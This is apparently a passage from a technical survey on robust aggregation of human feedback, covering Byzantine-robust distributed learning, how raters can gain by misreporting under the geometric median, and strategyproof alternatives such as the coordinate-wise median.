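The measure κ comes from distributed learning, in which many machines train one model together. Each machine uses its own data to compute a gradient, a vector describing how to adjust the model to fit that data, and a server averages the gradients. Since one faulty machine can ruin the average, researchers tried replacing the average with the geometric median and other robust rules.

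Researchers designed attacks in 2019 and 2020 that get past the standard robust rules, as *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) recounts. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) showed that most such rules can fail in realistic settings even without any Byzantine machines. It proposed using momentum, in which each machine sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging over time reduces the random variation between honest machines, which reduces the permitted error.

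Allouah and colleagues reduce the variance in another way, by replacing each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbors, including itself, before applying the geometric median. They tested this step, called mixing, on recognizing handwritten digits, with 4 of 17 machines Byzantine and very different data on each machine. Accuracy under the worst of five attacks was 58% with the geometric median alone and 75% with mixing, compared with 98% when no machine was faulty. Under one of the attacks, however, mixing lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. The theoretical benefit also depends on corrupt reports being rare. When one report in 100 is corrupt, mixing lowers the proved κ from about 4.1 to 0.4, but when two in ten are corrupt, mixing raises it from 7.1 to about 16.

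Unlike many of its competitors, the geometric median doesn't need a setting for how many reports to drop. A trimmed mean does, and Chen and colleagues prove that setting it too low can make the error arbitrarily large.

Recent work mostly uses the geometric median as a component or a point of comparison. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies it after mixing, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* uses a smoothed version in its experiments with Muon, a method for training neural networks. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to networks without a central server. With one Byzantine machine in ten, the adapted versions withstood reversed gradients better than methods based on the mean. Outside training, *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses the geometric median to find the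 consensus among texts that a language model has retrieved, some of which an attacker may have planted. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that when honest machines fall into several clusters, the geometric median can be a compromise that suits none of them.

### When honest raters disagree

The guarantee limits the error relative to how much honest raters disagree, so it is strongest when they agree. If they all submit the same report, the variance is zero and no minority can move the outcome, but the guarantee allows a large shift when they are divided.

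Suppose four of eight honest raters report (0, 0), one reports (0, 1) and three report (4, 0). Their geometric median is (0, 0), because the four reports there can supply four units of force and the other four pull away with a combined force of only about 3.2. Two Byzantine raters then join and also report (4, 0). The five reports at (4, 0) can supply five units of force, and the other five pull with slightly less because they do not all lie in the same direction, so the geometric median moves to (4, 0). This is about 1.3 standard deviations from the honest mean, well within the permitted 2.7. Neither Byzantine report is an outlier, since three honest raters submitted the same scores.

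*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that, for some placements of five reports, replacing one honest report can move the geometric median across the whole permitted range. For example, this happens when two reports are at each end of the range and the fifth moves from one end to the other.

In the example with ten raters, the three honest raters at (4, 0) get exactly what they reported, and the other five lose. The value of κ does not reflect this because it limits only the outcome's distance from the honest mean, not the direction. A strategic rater cares about the direction. The rater cannot pull harder than one unit by exaggerating, but can change the direction of the pull, and a well-chosen change can bring the outcome closer to the rater's target.

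## How a moderate lie pays under the geometric median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues show with only three raters that a rater can gain by lying under the geometric median. In a version of their example with convenient numbers, one rater reports (0, 0) for helpfulness and caution. The far rater gives the same caution score but an enormous helpfulness score, such as (1,000,000, 0). The strategic rater knows both of these reports and has the target (0, 3.46), where 3.46 is 2√3 rounded.

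The example is easiest to solve in the limit where the far rater is infinitely far away, because the far rater's pull then always points right. As the previous section noted, three unit pulls cancel only at 120 degrees to one another. *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem in the Light of Convex Analysis* (Nguyen, 2013) gives a short proof. If the unit vectors u, v and w sum to zero, taking the inner product of the sum with u gives u·v + u·w = −1. Doing the same with v and w gives two more equations, and the only solution to all three is u·v = u·w = v·w = −1/2, which is the cosine of 120 degrees.

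So the rater at (0, 0) must pull down and to the left, at 120 degrees to the far rater's pull, which puts the outcome on a ray that rises from (0, 0) at 60 degrees to the horizontal. The strategic rater must pull up and to the left, also at 120 degrees to the far rater's pull.

If the strategic rater honestly reports the target, (0, 3.46), the outcome is (1, 1.73). The target is 1 to the left of this outcome and 1.73 above it, which is the required direction, and the distance between them is √(1 + 3) = 2. If the rater reports (1, 3.46) instead, the outcome is (1.5, 2.60). The false report is 0.5 to the left of this outcome and 0.87 above it, again in the required direction. The outcome is now √(2.25 + 0.75) = 1.73 from the target. The strategic gain, which is the honest distance divided by the distance after the best lie, is 2/√3, or about 1.15.

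This figure is a limit that no real panel quite reaches. The same target gives the following results when the far rater is at a finite distance.

| Far rater's report | Distance to target after honesty | Distance to target after the best lie | Strategic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.06 |
| (100, 0) | 2.06 | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| Infinitely far right | 2 | 1.73 | 1.15 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, then, this rater would gain about 6%.

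### Strength and direction

The geometric median limits the strength of each rater's pull to one unit but leaves the direction free. At the honest outcome (1, 1.73), the strategic rater's pull is half a unit to the left and 0.87 units up. The leftward part resists the far rater on helpfulness. If the strategic rater reports (1, 3.46) instead, the full unit of pull at the honest outcome is straight up, toward more caution. The pulls no longer cancel, so the outcome moves until they do, at (1.5, 2.60). The strategic rater gains overall, because the outcome is half a point further from the target on helpfulness but 0.87 points closer on caution.

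The size of the gain comes from a right triangle. The point on the ray closest to the target is (1.5, 2.60), where the line from the target meets the ray at 90 degrees. After an honest report, the line from the target to the outcome meets the ray at 60 degrees. The honest distance is the hypotenuse and the shortest distance is the leg opposite the 60° angle, so their ratio is 1/sin 60° = 2/√3.

On a line, a rater can pull the outcome only left or right, and an honest report already pulls it toward the rater's target. In the plane, a rater can pull in any direction, and pulling straight at the target does not always bring the outcome closest to it, because the other raters' pulls change direction as the outcome moves.

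Under the mean, by contrast, a liar can change the strength of their pull. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients who train a shared model, each on their own data. Each client wants only a model that fits their own data. If they are all honest, the model's single parameter settles at 1.25. A client who wants it to be 0 can bring it down to 0.94 by sending three times the true gradient, which moves it further from the 2 that another client wants.

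Exaggeration can also help under the geometric median, but only because it changes the direction of the rater's pull. In the limiting example, the strategic rater can move the outcome to (1.5, 2.60) by reporting (0, 5.20), where the caution score is 1.5 times the true one. The direction from the honest outcome to that report is steeper than the direction to the target. If the rater reports a caution score above 6.93, the outcome overshoots and ends up further from the target than it would under an honest report.

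### The general menu

The same reasoning gives a rater's menu for any number of raters. Let V be the number of other raters and x₁, …, x_V their reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the menu consists of the points z where the others' average pull has a norm, or length, of at most 1/V:

‖ (1/V) Σ (xᵢ − z) / ‖xᵢ − z‖ ‖ ≤ 1/V.

Multiplying both sides by V says that the others' total pull is at most one unit. If it is more than that, the remaining rater cannot cancel it, so z cannot be the outcome. If it is one unit or less, the rater can simply report z, and that report holds the outcome in place. (If z coincides with somebody else's report, that report can supply any pull of up to one unit, and z is on the menu if some choice of that pull satisfies the condition.)

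In the limiting example, V is 2. At a point whose direction from (0, 0) makes an angle θ with the horizontal, the two other pulls add up to 2 sin(θ/2) units, which is at most one unit when θ is at most 60 degrees. The menu is therefore a wedge that opens to the right, from 60 degrees below the horizontal to 60 degrees above it. The ray in the example is its upper edge. A report inside the wedge becomes the outcome. If the report is outside, the outcome is on one of the edges or at the corner (0, 0).

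Whether a rater has a reason to lie therefore depends on where their target is. A rater whose target is inside the wedge gets it by reporting honestly. A rater whose target is more than 150 degrees from the far rater's direction also has no reason to lie, because the nearest point on the menu is (0, 0), which an honest report produces. Every other rater can gain by lying. The gain is 1.15 for targets between 60 and 120 degrees, and it falls to zero as the angle increases from 120 to 150 degrees. Lying helps for half of all possible target directions.

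A rater can get any item on this menu by reporting it, as under a strategyproof rule. But an honest rater whose target is off the menu does not always get the nearest item, so the geometric median is not strategyproof. Other rules also fail, since Jia proves that a strategyproof rule has to favor a particular set of axes if it is anonymous and unanimous, limits each rater's influence, and moves with the reports when they all shift together.

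### Why outlier filters miss the lie

A company might try to catch such lies by discarding any report too far from the geometric median. In the limiting example, the strategic rater can avoid this by reporting (1.5, 2.60). The geometric median is then the same point, so the report's distance from it is zero and no such filter would remove it. The honest report is 2 away from the outcome it produces. The filter would first discard the report of the far rater, who may be sincere.

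The same strategy works for any number of raters. The liar can get the best outcome on the menu by reporting it, and that report looks as typical as possible because it equals the outcome. In the example, it is also closer than the true target to both of the other reports, and its distance to the rater at (0, 0) is 3 instead of 3.46.

This is the opposite of what a filter is built to find. A Byzantine rater does damage by moving the outcome far from where it should be. In the example, such a rater could move the outcome all the way to the far rater's report by submitting the same report. That would leave a strategic rater with the target (0, 3.46) much worse off. A lie helps this strategic rater only if it leaves the outcome less than 2 away from the target, which rules out every large change. However, sabotage can also be inconspicuous. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets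 via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that in distributed learning, Byzantine machines can do serious harm while staying within the honest machines' spread.

A filter can still limit the size of a lie. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a system that gives less weight to evaluators whose feedback strays too far from a noisy estimate of the truth. If truthful evaluators are off by σ on average, an adversary must keep its average bias to at most 2σ to retain as much weight as they do. The paper concludes that such an adversary is effectively harmless, which is reasonable when there is one true answer and σ is small. But when raters sincerely want different things, their reports vary widely even without errors. A filter must then either tolerate deviations large enough to be worth lying for or silence people with unusual views.

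Screening may make the reports less informative. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that when most reports lie close to a line, a strategic rater does best by reporting a point closer to that line than their true target. If many raters do this, the reports move closer to the line, which strengthens everyone else's incentive to do the same. In the extreme, people would stop expressing any view on the less contested questions. The example suggests that this need not happen, since (0, 5.20) works just as well as (1.5, 2.60) and is further from the line through the other two reports. But a filter is more likely to discard (0, 5.20), so liars would have a reason to prefer (1.5, 2.60).

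### What the liar has to know

The strategic rater in the example knows both of the other reports. Suppose instead that the rater knows that one report is (0, 0) and that the other comes from a far rater, but is wrong about which side the far rater is on. The table compares honesty with three lies that are equally good when the far rater is on the right.

| Report | Distance from the report to (0, 0) | Outcome's distance to target, far rater on the right | Outcome's distance to target, far rater on the left |
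|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3.46), honest | 3.46 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 2.60) | 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| (1, 3.46) | 3.61 | 1.73 | 2.65 |
| (0, 5.20) | 5.20 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The least conspicuous lie, (1.5, 2.60), is also the riskiest. If the far rater is on the left, the outcome is (0, 0), which is 3.46 from the target. A rater who wants the smallest expected distance should tell this lie only if at least 85% sure that the far rater is on the right. For the lie (1, 3.46), the threshold is 71%.

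The exaggerated report (0, 5.20) helps in both cases, but whether it helps depends on what the other two raters report. If they report (−1, 3.46) and (1, 3.46), an honest report gives the strategic rater exactly the target. Reporting (0, 5.20) instead makes the three reports the corners of an equilateral triangle and moves the outcome to its center, 0.58 from the target.

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure how much a cautious liar must know. They call a lie profitable if it helps for some combination of the others' reports, and safe if it hurts for none. A rule's RAT-degree (risk-avoiding truthfulness degree) is the smallest number of other participants whose reports someone must know to have a lie that is both safe and profitable. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the degree is 0, because bidding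 slightly less than the item is worth to you never leaves you worse off than bidding its full value. A strategyproof rule with n participants has degree n.

For the geometric median with three raters, the degree is 2, the highest possible for a rule that is not strategyproof, because no lie is safe until the rater knows both of the other reports. Suppose a rater knows only one of them. The unknown report might be the mirror image of the known one, on the opposite side of the rater's target. The two pulls would then cancel at the target, so an honest report would produce the target exactly and any lie would move the outcome away. This argument does not hold for every larger panel. If the known raters' combined pull on the target exceeds two units of force, an honest report cannot produce the target whatever the one unknown rater reports, so a lie no longer risks spoiling a perfect outcome.

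Hiding the other reports also discourages lying in ordinary elections. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) proves that under many common voting rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no lie that is sometimes better than honesty and never worse. But partial information can be enough for a voter who accepts some risk. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) describes over 100,000 neural networks trained to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters, using only summaries such as each candidate's number of first-place votes. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count, which awards points by rank, but had little success against instant-runoff voting, although a voter with full information could often manipulate that too. These experiments used ranked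 ballots rather than points in a plane, but they show that a rule that can be manipulated in theory may still be hard to exploit with limited information.

Under the geometric median, a rater can gain by lying with only a fairly rough idea of the others' reports. Here the liar needs to know the direction in which the far rater pulls the outcome, but not how far away that rater is. A liar who assumes that the far rater is infinitely far away would report (1.5, 2.60). If the far rater is at (100, 0), the outcome is 1.81 from the liar's target, which is practically the best available. Even if the far rater is at (10, 0), the distance is 2.35, compared with 2.44 for an honest report.

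A liar also doesn't need to know who submitted which report, because the menu depends only on the others' total pull at each point. An experienced rater at a company that rates thousands of similar answers could estimate that pull from past scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators become strategic once they understand how the company combines their reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect the effort of gathering information and computing the best lie, along with the risk of exposure, to deter people when the possible gain is small. In a larger panel, the total pull is easier to predict but each rater has a smaller share of it, and the gain from lying then depends on how the other reports are spread.

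## How much one rater can gain in a large crowd

Suppose 100 raters have scored an answer for helpfulness and caution, and one more rater is about to report. Scores are relative to the center of the crowd, so they can be negative. The 100 raters form four groups of 25 at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), which are twice as far apart on helpfulness as on caution. Without the last rater, the geometric median is (0, 0), because the pulls of opposite groups cancel there.

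The last rater has one unit of force against 100, so the outcome stays close to (0, 0) whatever they report. Their menu is therefore small. It also has a simple shape, so we can calculate how much they can gain by lying.

### The menu is nearly an ellipse

Let V be the number of other raters and L(z) the average distance from a point z to their reports:

L(z) = (1/V) Σ ‖z − xᵢ‖.

The gradient of L has the same length as the others' average pull, so the menu consists of the points where this length is at most 1/V. At the center the gradient is zero. A short distance away it is approximately Hz, where H is the Hessian of L at the center, meaning the matrix of its second derivatives. With the center as the origin, the menu is therefore approximately the set of points z with

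‖Hz‖ ≤ 1/V.

In two dimensions this is an ellipse, and in more dimensions it is an ellipsoid.

The Hessian H measures how strongly the crowd's pull opposes a move of the outcome in each direction. A report's pull keeps the same direction when the outcome moves straight toward the report, but it turns when the outcome moves sideways, and it turns more when the report is close. For a report at distance s in the direction of the unit vector u, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the contribution to H as (I − uuᵀ)/s, where I is the identity matrix. H is the average of these contributions.

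The four camps lie mostly to the left and right of the center, so they resist a change in caution more than a change in helpfulness. H is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.089 for helpfulness and 0.358 for caution. The menu extends 1/(100 × 0.089), or about 0.11 points, from the center in helpfulness, but only 0.028 points in caution. The last rater can therefore move the outcome four times as far in helpfulness, the more contested score, as in caution.

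### Where honesty and the best lie lead

Suppose the last rater's target t lies outside the menu. At the honest outcome z, the rater's pull cancels the pull of everyone else, so t − z is parallel to Hz.

At the point of the menu nearest to the target, by contrast, the line to the target meets the edge of the menu at a right angle. On the edge, ‖Hz‖² equals 1/V², and the gradient of ‖Hz‖² is 2H²z, so t − z is parallel to H²z at the nearest point.

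The two conditions agree for every target only if Hz and H²z always point in the same direction. This requires H to be a multiple of the identity, which makes the menu a circle or a sphere. If the menu has any other shape, some raters can gain by lying.

The point (0.1, 0.0125) is on the edge of the menu in the example. There Hz points in the direction (2, 1) and H²z points in the direction (1, 2), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. If a rater's target is a tiny distance from this point in the direction (2, 1), an honest report produces this point as the outcome. The edge of the menu is almost straight at this scale, and the shortest distance from the target to the edge is 0.8 times the distance from the target to the honest outcome. The strategic gain is therefore 1/0.8 = 1.25. A rater whose target is directly to the right of the center or directly above it gains nothing, because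 Hz and H²z are parallel there.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the skew of H by the worst direction:

SKEW(H) = max ‖w‖ ‖Hw‖ / (w·Hw) − 1,

where the maximum is over all nonzero vectors w. Here w stands for the direction of the honest pull, and the fraction is one divided by the cosine of the angle between w and Hw. In the ellipsoid approximation, no rater's strategic gain exceeds 1 + SKEW(H).

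The skew depends on Λ, the largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest, which compares the crowd's strongest resistance with its weakest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ SKEW(H) ≤ Λ − 1,

and that the left-hand side is the exact value in two dimensions. It is in fact exact in every dimension. Rao (2005), in *Antieigenvalues and antisingularvalues of a matrix and applications to problems in statistics*, gives the smallest possible cosine between w and Hw as 2√Λ/(1 + Λ), whatever the dimension, and notes that several mathematicians discovered this independently from 1943 onward. The difference from the upper bound is large.

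| Λ | Exact skew | Upper bound Λ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 100 | 4.05 | 99 |

With a skew of 0.25, some rater who reports honestly ends up 25% further from the target than they would with the best lie. With a skew of 4.05, an honest rater can end up about five times as far away.

### No limit covers every crowd

In the three-rater example of the previous section, the gain was at most 1.15. Theorem 1 of El-Mhamdi and colleagues states that the gain has no finite upper bound over all possible sets of reports, even when the reports do not lie on a line.

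The proof uses four camps at (±X, ±1). For this crowd Λ is X², so moving the camps further apart on helpfulness can make the menu arbitrarily flat. The proof fixes X and then adds raters in equal numbers to each camp until the menu is close enough to an ellipse. It places the strategic rater's target just outside the menu, in the worst direction. To ensure that the lie leads to a point inside the menu, the proof puts the new outcome twice as far from the target as the edge of the ellipse is. This reduces the gain, but the gain still exceeds (1 + X²)/(8X), which grows without limit as X increases. At X = 80 this bound is about 10.

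Only a rater with a very particular target gains this much, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to lie to be uncommon in practice.

### A limit for large random crowds

Theorem 2 gives a limit when the others' reports come independently from one probability distribution. H now stands for the Hessian of the expected distance to a random report, taken at the distribution's geometric median. For any small margin ε and any small probability δ, there is a crowd size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rater's strategic gain exceeds

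1 + SKEW(H) + ε.

This holds for every target and every lie at once, so it applies even if the strategic rater knows all the other reports. The only randomness is in the other raters' reports. The theorem does not give the number of raters a particular panel needs.

The theorem assumes that the distribution has a smooth density on a convex region containing all the reports, that the average length of a report is finite, and that the reports have at least five dimensions. The last condition comes from the step of the proof that shows the menu is convex, meaning that it has no dents. This step uses the third derivatives of the average distance. At distance s from a report, the third derivative of the distance grows like 1/s² as s shrinks, so its variance is finite only if the average of 1/s⁴ is finite. In d dimensions, the volume at distance s is proportional to s to the power d − 1, so this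 average is finite only when d is at least 5. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not show that larger gains are possible in lower dimensions.

The five attributes of the HelpSteer2 dataset would just meet this condition, but its annotators gave whole-number scores, which have no density. With such scores, a single rater may have even less influence. If the others' geometric median coincides with a report that dozens of raters submitted, those reports can often keep it there when the last rater adds one more unit of force. The last rater's menu is then a single point, so lying does not change the outcome.

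Independence is harder to justify as an assumption when raters are strategic, because raters who belong to the same campaign or adjust their reports to one another do not report independently.

### Large percentages of small distances

The strategic gain is a ratio of two distances, so it can be large even when both are tiny. In the proof of Theorem 1, the distance from the target to the honest outcome is V to the power −3/2, where V is the number of other raters. With 10,000 other raters, this distance is a millionth of a point, so the rater can move the outcome at most that much closer to the target, however large the gain.

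The example with four camps of 25 raters shows how the two measures diverge. In every row below, the honest outcome is (0.1, 0.0125) and the target lies in the direction (2, 1) from it, but the distance to the target differs. The figures use the ellipse approximation.

| Distance to target after honesty | Distance after the best lie | Strategic gain | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 1.24 | 0.0002 |
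| 0.01 | 0.0083 | 1.20 | 0.0017 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

The rater with the largest percentage gain has the smallest absolute gain. Most raters in this crowd have targets a point or more from the center, and for them even the best possible false report reduces the distance between the outcome and their target by well under 1%.

The improvement also shrinks as the crowd grows. It cannot exceed the menu's width, because the honest outcome and the outcome after the best lie are both on the menu, and that width is proportional to 1/V. If the same four camps had 1,000 members instead of 100, the last row's improvement would fall from about 0.006 points to about 0.0006. The limit on the percentage gain would stay at 25%, because adding raters in the same proportions does not change H.

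A company that cares about how far a lie can move its model should therefore look at the improvement in points. The percentage predicts behavior better if raters judge a lie by how much of their remaining disagreement it removes, although it would be odd for a rater to go to much trouble for a thousandth of a point.

But a bloc of 5,000 raters with the same target has as much influence over 500,000 others as one rater has over 100. The table applies to the bloc unchanged, although each member is a tiny part of the crowd.

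### A simulation with 500,000 raters

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a bloc of this size. They drew 500,000 reports from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance c in one dimension and 1/c in the other, so the standard deviation was c times as large in the first dimension as in the second. The 5,000 strategic raters, about 1% of the vote, all had the same target.

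To find a vulnerable target, the researchers worked out how far the bloc could push the outcome in each dimension separately and combined the two extremes into one point. They then searched a grid of false reports near that target for the best one. The percentage gain increased with c, with plotted values from 0 to roughly 15% for c up to about 40.

This is a small gain for a crowd 40 times as spread out in one dimension as in the other. We can compare the gain with the skew of H, although Theorem 2 does not formally cover two dimensions. A Gaussian crowd with c = 40 has a Λ of about 4.1 and a skew of about 0.26, while four camps at (±40, ±1) have a Λ of 1,600 and a skew of 19.

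A Gaussian crowd has many reports near the center, including some almost directly above and below it. When the outcome moves left or right, the pulls from these nearby reports change direction sharply and resist the move. Four distant camps leave the middle empty, so little holds the outcome in place. A crowd's vulnerability therefore depends less on how widely its members disagree than on whether it lacks moderates.

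The measured gain is also below the limit of 26% because the chosen target was not the worst possible. On a perfect ellipse with the same Λ, a target at the corner of the enclosing rectangle gives a gain of about 18%. A grid search may also miss the best lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues caution that an effective lie may exist even when a search finds none.

### A spiral toward the most divisive question

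These calculations hold the other reports fixed, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues predict that strategic raters will flatten the reports in a self-reinforcing spiral.

The ellipse shows how this would happen. When the target t is far away compared with the size of the menu, the direction from the outcome to the target is nearly the direction of t, so H²z is nearly parallel to t at the best outcome z. The report has to pull in the direction of Hz, which is nearly the direction of H⁻¹t. In the crowd of four camps, H⁻¹ shrinks the caution score by a factor of four relative to the helpfulness score. A rater with the target (2, 1) should therefore either understate their view on caution by reporting (2, 0.25) or exaggerate their view on helpfulness by reporting (8, 1), which lies in the same direction.

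Suppose all 100 raters reason this way and understate their views on caution. The camps are now at (±2, ±0.25). By symmetry the outcome is still (0, 0), so nobody has gained. But Λ has risen from 4 to 64, and the best report for a rater with the target (2, 1) is now about (2, 0.016) if the crowd is large enough for the ellipse approximation to hold. After two rounds, the reports contain almost no information about caution.

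The first round also gives each rater more power. One more rater could move helpfulness from the center by 0.11 points with the original reports, but by about 0.87 points with the flattened ones. A large crowd therefore limits one rater's influence less when the others have already distorted their reports.

With a Gaussian crowd, the same calculation does not end in collapse, because the reports near the center keep Λ below 2. Suppose the raters' targets are twice as spread out in helpfulness as in caution, and in each round everyone reports their true helpfulness score and adjusts their caution score to the new H. The spiral stops when the reports are about 3.75 times as spread out in helpfulness as in caution. Raters then report a little over half of their true deviation from the center on caution.

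El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer the spiral from the proof of Theorem 1 and do not report observing it. Their simulation could not have produced it, because the other 500,000 reports stayed fixed. For it to happen in practice, raters would have to know how the other reports are distributed and respond repeatedly, as might happen when a company publishes its scores and surveys the same people again.

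### Raters who care more about one score

So far we have assumed that a rater cares equally about both scores. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also consider raters who minimize ‖S(z − t)‖, where the matrix S gives how much each dimension matters to them. For a rater who cares twice as much about helpfulness, S is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The limit on the percentage gain, now measured in this weighted distance, is SKEW(S⁻¹HS⁻¹). For the original four camps at (±2, ±1), this limit depends on the rater's priorities as follows.

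| What the rater cares about | Λ of S⁻¹HS⁻¹ | Largest percentage gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores equally | 4 | 25% |
| Helpfulness twice as much | 16 | 112.5% |
| Caution twice as much | 1 | 0% |

Raters who care most about the question that divides the crowd have the strongest incentive to lie. This is awkward for the geometric median, since a question often divides people because they care about it. Raters who care mainly about the less divisive question have less incentive, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly.

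### Rescaling the scores before taking the median

The geometric median depends on the units of each score, as an earlier section showed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose using this dependence deliberately. Their skewed geometric median multiplies every report by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median, and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹ to return to the original units. This is the point z that minimizes the average of ‖Σ(z − xᵢ)‖. The breakdown point is still one half, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ keeps a bounded outcome bounded.

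Write H_Σ for the Hessian of this new average at its own minimum. Theorem 3, for which El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a sketch of a proof, limits the percentage gain to SKEW(S⁻¹H_ΣS⁻¹) under the assumptions of Theorem 2. The skew is zero only for a multiple of the identity. Setting S⁻¹H_ΣS⁻¹ equal to kI and multiplying by S on both sides gives

H_Σ = kS².

The printed theorem has S^(1/2) instead of S², which appears to be a mistake. Substituting S^(1/2) gives S^(−3/2), which is not a multiple of the identity unless S is. The proof of a later result in the same paper derives S², and so does its worked example. In that example, a rater cares Y times as much about the first dimension, and the Hessian that removes the incentive has entries in the ratio of 1 to 1/Y², as S² does. For a rater who cares equally about all dimensions, both versions require H_Σ to be a multiple of the identity.

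El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the remedy as weakening the raters' pull along the polarized dimension. For a Gaussian crowd, their formula implies the opposite. If reports are twice as spread out in helpfulness as in caution, and raters care equally about both, the limit on the gain is only about 1.5% without rescaling. Doubling the caution scores, which gives both scores the same spread, raises the limit to 25%. Multiplying the caution scores by about 0.8 instead lowers it to zero.

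The reason is that a rater who lies in this crowd gives up some influence on caution to gain influence on helpfulness. If the rule already makes that trade for honest raters, they gain nothing by making it themselves. On a line, Moulin's phantom votes similarly reproduced the outcome that raters would otherwise reach by exaggerating.

The right Σ is generally hard to find because the problem is circular. The company needs a Σ that gives H_Σ the right shape, but H_Σ depends on the skewed median and the distances to the reports, which both change with Σ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable Σ always exists, whether it is unique apart from its overall scale, and how to compute it.

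No rescaling Σ works for the four camps, the kind of crowd in which a rater gains most by lying. The camps have no density, so they fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Under any rescaling, a report's pull keeps the same direction when the outcome moves straight toward that report. All the reports lie along two lines through the center, and a short calculation shows that the caution entry of H_Σ is always four times the helpfulness entry, so H_Σ is never a multiple of the identity.

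If a company estimates Σ from the reports, raters can also try to manipulate that estimate, a possibility Theorem 3 leaves out because it treats Σ as fixed. The company would also need to know what raters care about. If two raters have priorities S and T, removing the incentive to lie for both requires H_Σ to be a multiple of both S² and T². El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless S and T are proportional. So if one rater cares more about helpfulness and another more about caution, no skewed geometric median removes the incentive for both.

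## The coordinate-wise median

Suppose five raters have the targets (0, 0), (2, 2), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (5, 1) for helpfulness and caution, and all report honestly. The helpfulness scores in ascending order are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and so are the caution scores. The median of each list is 2, so the coordinate-wise median is (2, 2).

The rater with the target (5, 1) would like more helpfulness and less caution. The other four helpfulness scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so this rater can put the median helpfulness score anywhere from 1 to 2. The other caution scores are 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the rater can put the median caution score anywhere from 2 to 3. The rater can set the two medians independently, so the menu is a square with its lower right corner at (2, 2). That corner is the point in the square nearest to (5, 1), and an honest report already produces it.

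### Why honesty is a best choice

The same argument works for any odd number of raters and any number of coordinates. In each coordinate j, as on a line, the rule clips the remaining rater's score to the interval between the two middle scores of the others. The menu is therefore a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The squared distance from the target t to a point z in the box is

(z₁ − t₁)² + … + (z_d − t_d)².

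Each term involves only one coordinate, and in a box the choice of one coordinate does not restrict the others. The rater can therefore minimize each term separately by choosing the point in each interval closest to tⱼ. That point is tⱼ clipped to the interval, which is the median in that coordinate when the rater reports honestly. With an even number of raters, the company must again decide in advance which of the two middle scores to take in each coordinate.

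An honest rater may still be unhappy with the result. In the earlier three-rater example, the rater with the target (0, 3.46) could gain by lying under the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median removes the reason to lie, here by giving this rater no influence over caution. Both of the other raters gave a caution score of 0, so the median caution score is 0 whatever the third rater reports. The outcome is (0, 0), which is 3.46 from the target, compared with 2 after an honest report under the geometric median.

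The rule is also robust, in that each coordinate of the outcome stays within the range of the honest scores for that coordinate as long as corrupt reports are a minority. In the earlier example with 31 raters, ten Byzantine reports raised the geometric median's caution score to 0.68, but the coordinate-wise median has a caution score of 0, like every honest report.

The proof also holds when raters care more about some coordinates than others. If a rater cares ten times as much about caution, the caution term gets a weight of ten, but the rater still minimizes each term separately and gets the same best outcome. One rule therefore works for raters with different priorities, which no skewed geometric median can do.

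### Other strategyproof rules in the plane

A company can change the coordinate-wise median in two ways and keep it strategyproof under Euclidean preferences. It can add phantom votes to each coordinate, as on a line. It can also rotate the axes, because rotation does not change distances. For example, it could take the median of helpfulness plus caution and the median of helpfulness minus caution. For the five raters above, the sums are 0, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and the differences are −4, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The medians are 6 and 0, which gives the outcome (3, 3) instead of (2, 2).

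Kim and Roush (1984), in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, proved that every anonymous, continuous and strategyproof rule in the plane takes medians along some pair of axes, possibly with phantom votes. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken proved two related theorems in 1992 and 1993. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, collect all three theorems for an odd number of raters with Euclidean preferences.

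| Condition added to anonymity and strategyproofness | Phantom votes in each coordinate |
|---|---|
| Continuity | n + 1 |
| Unanimity | n − 1 |
| Efficiency | None |

A phantom vote may lie infinitely far out, in which case it only shifts which report the rule selects.

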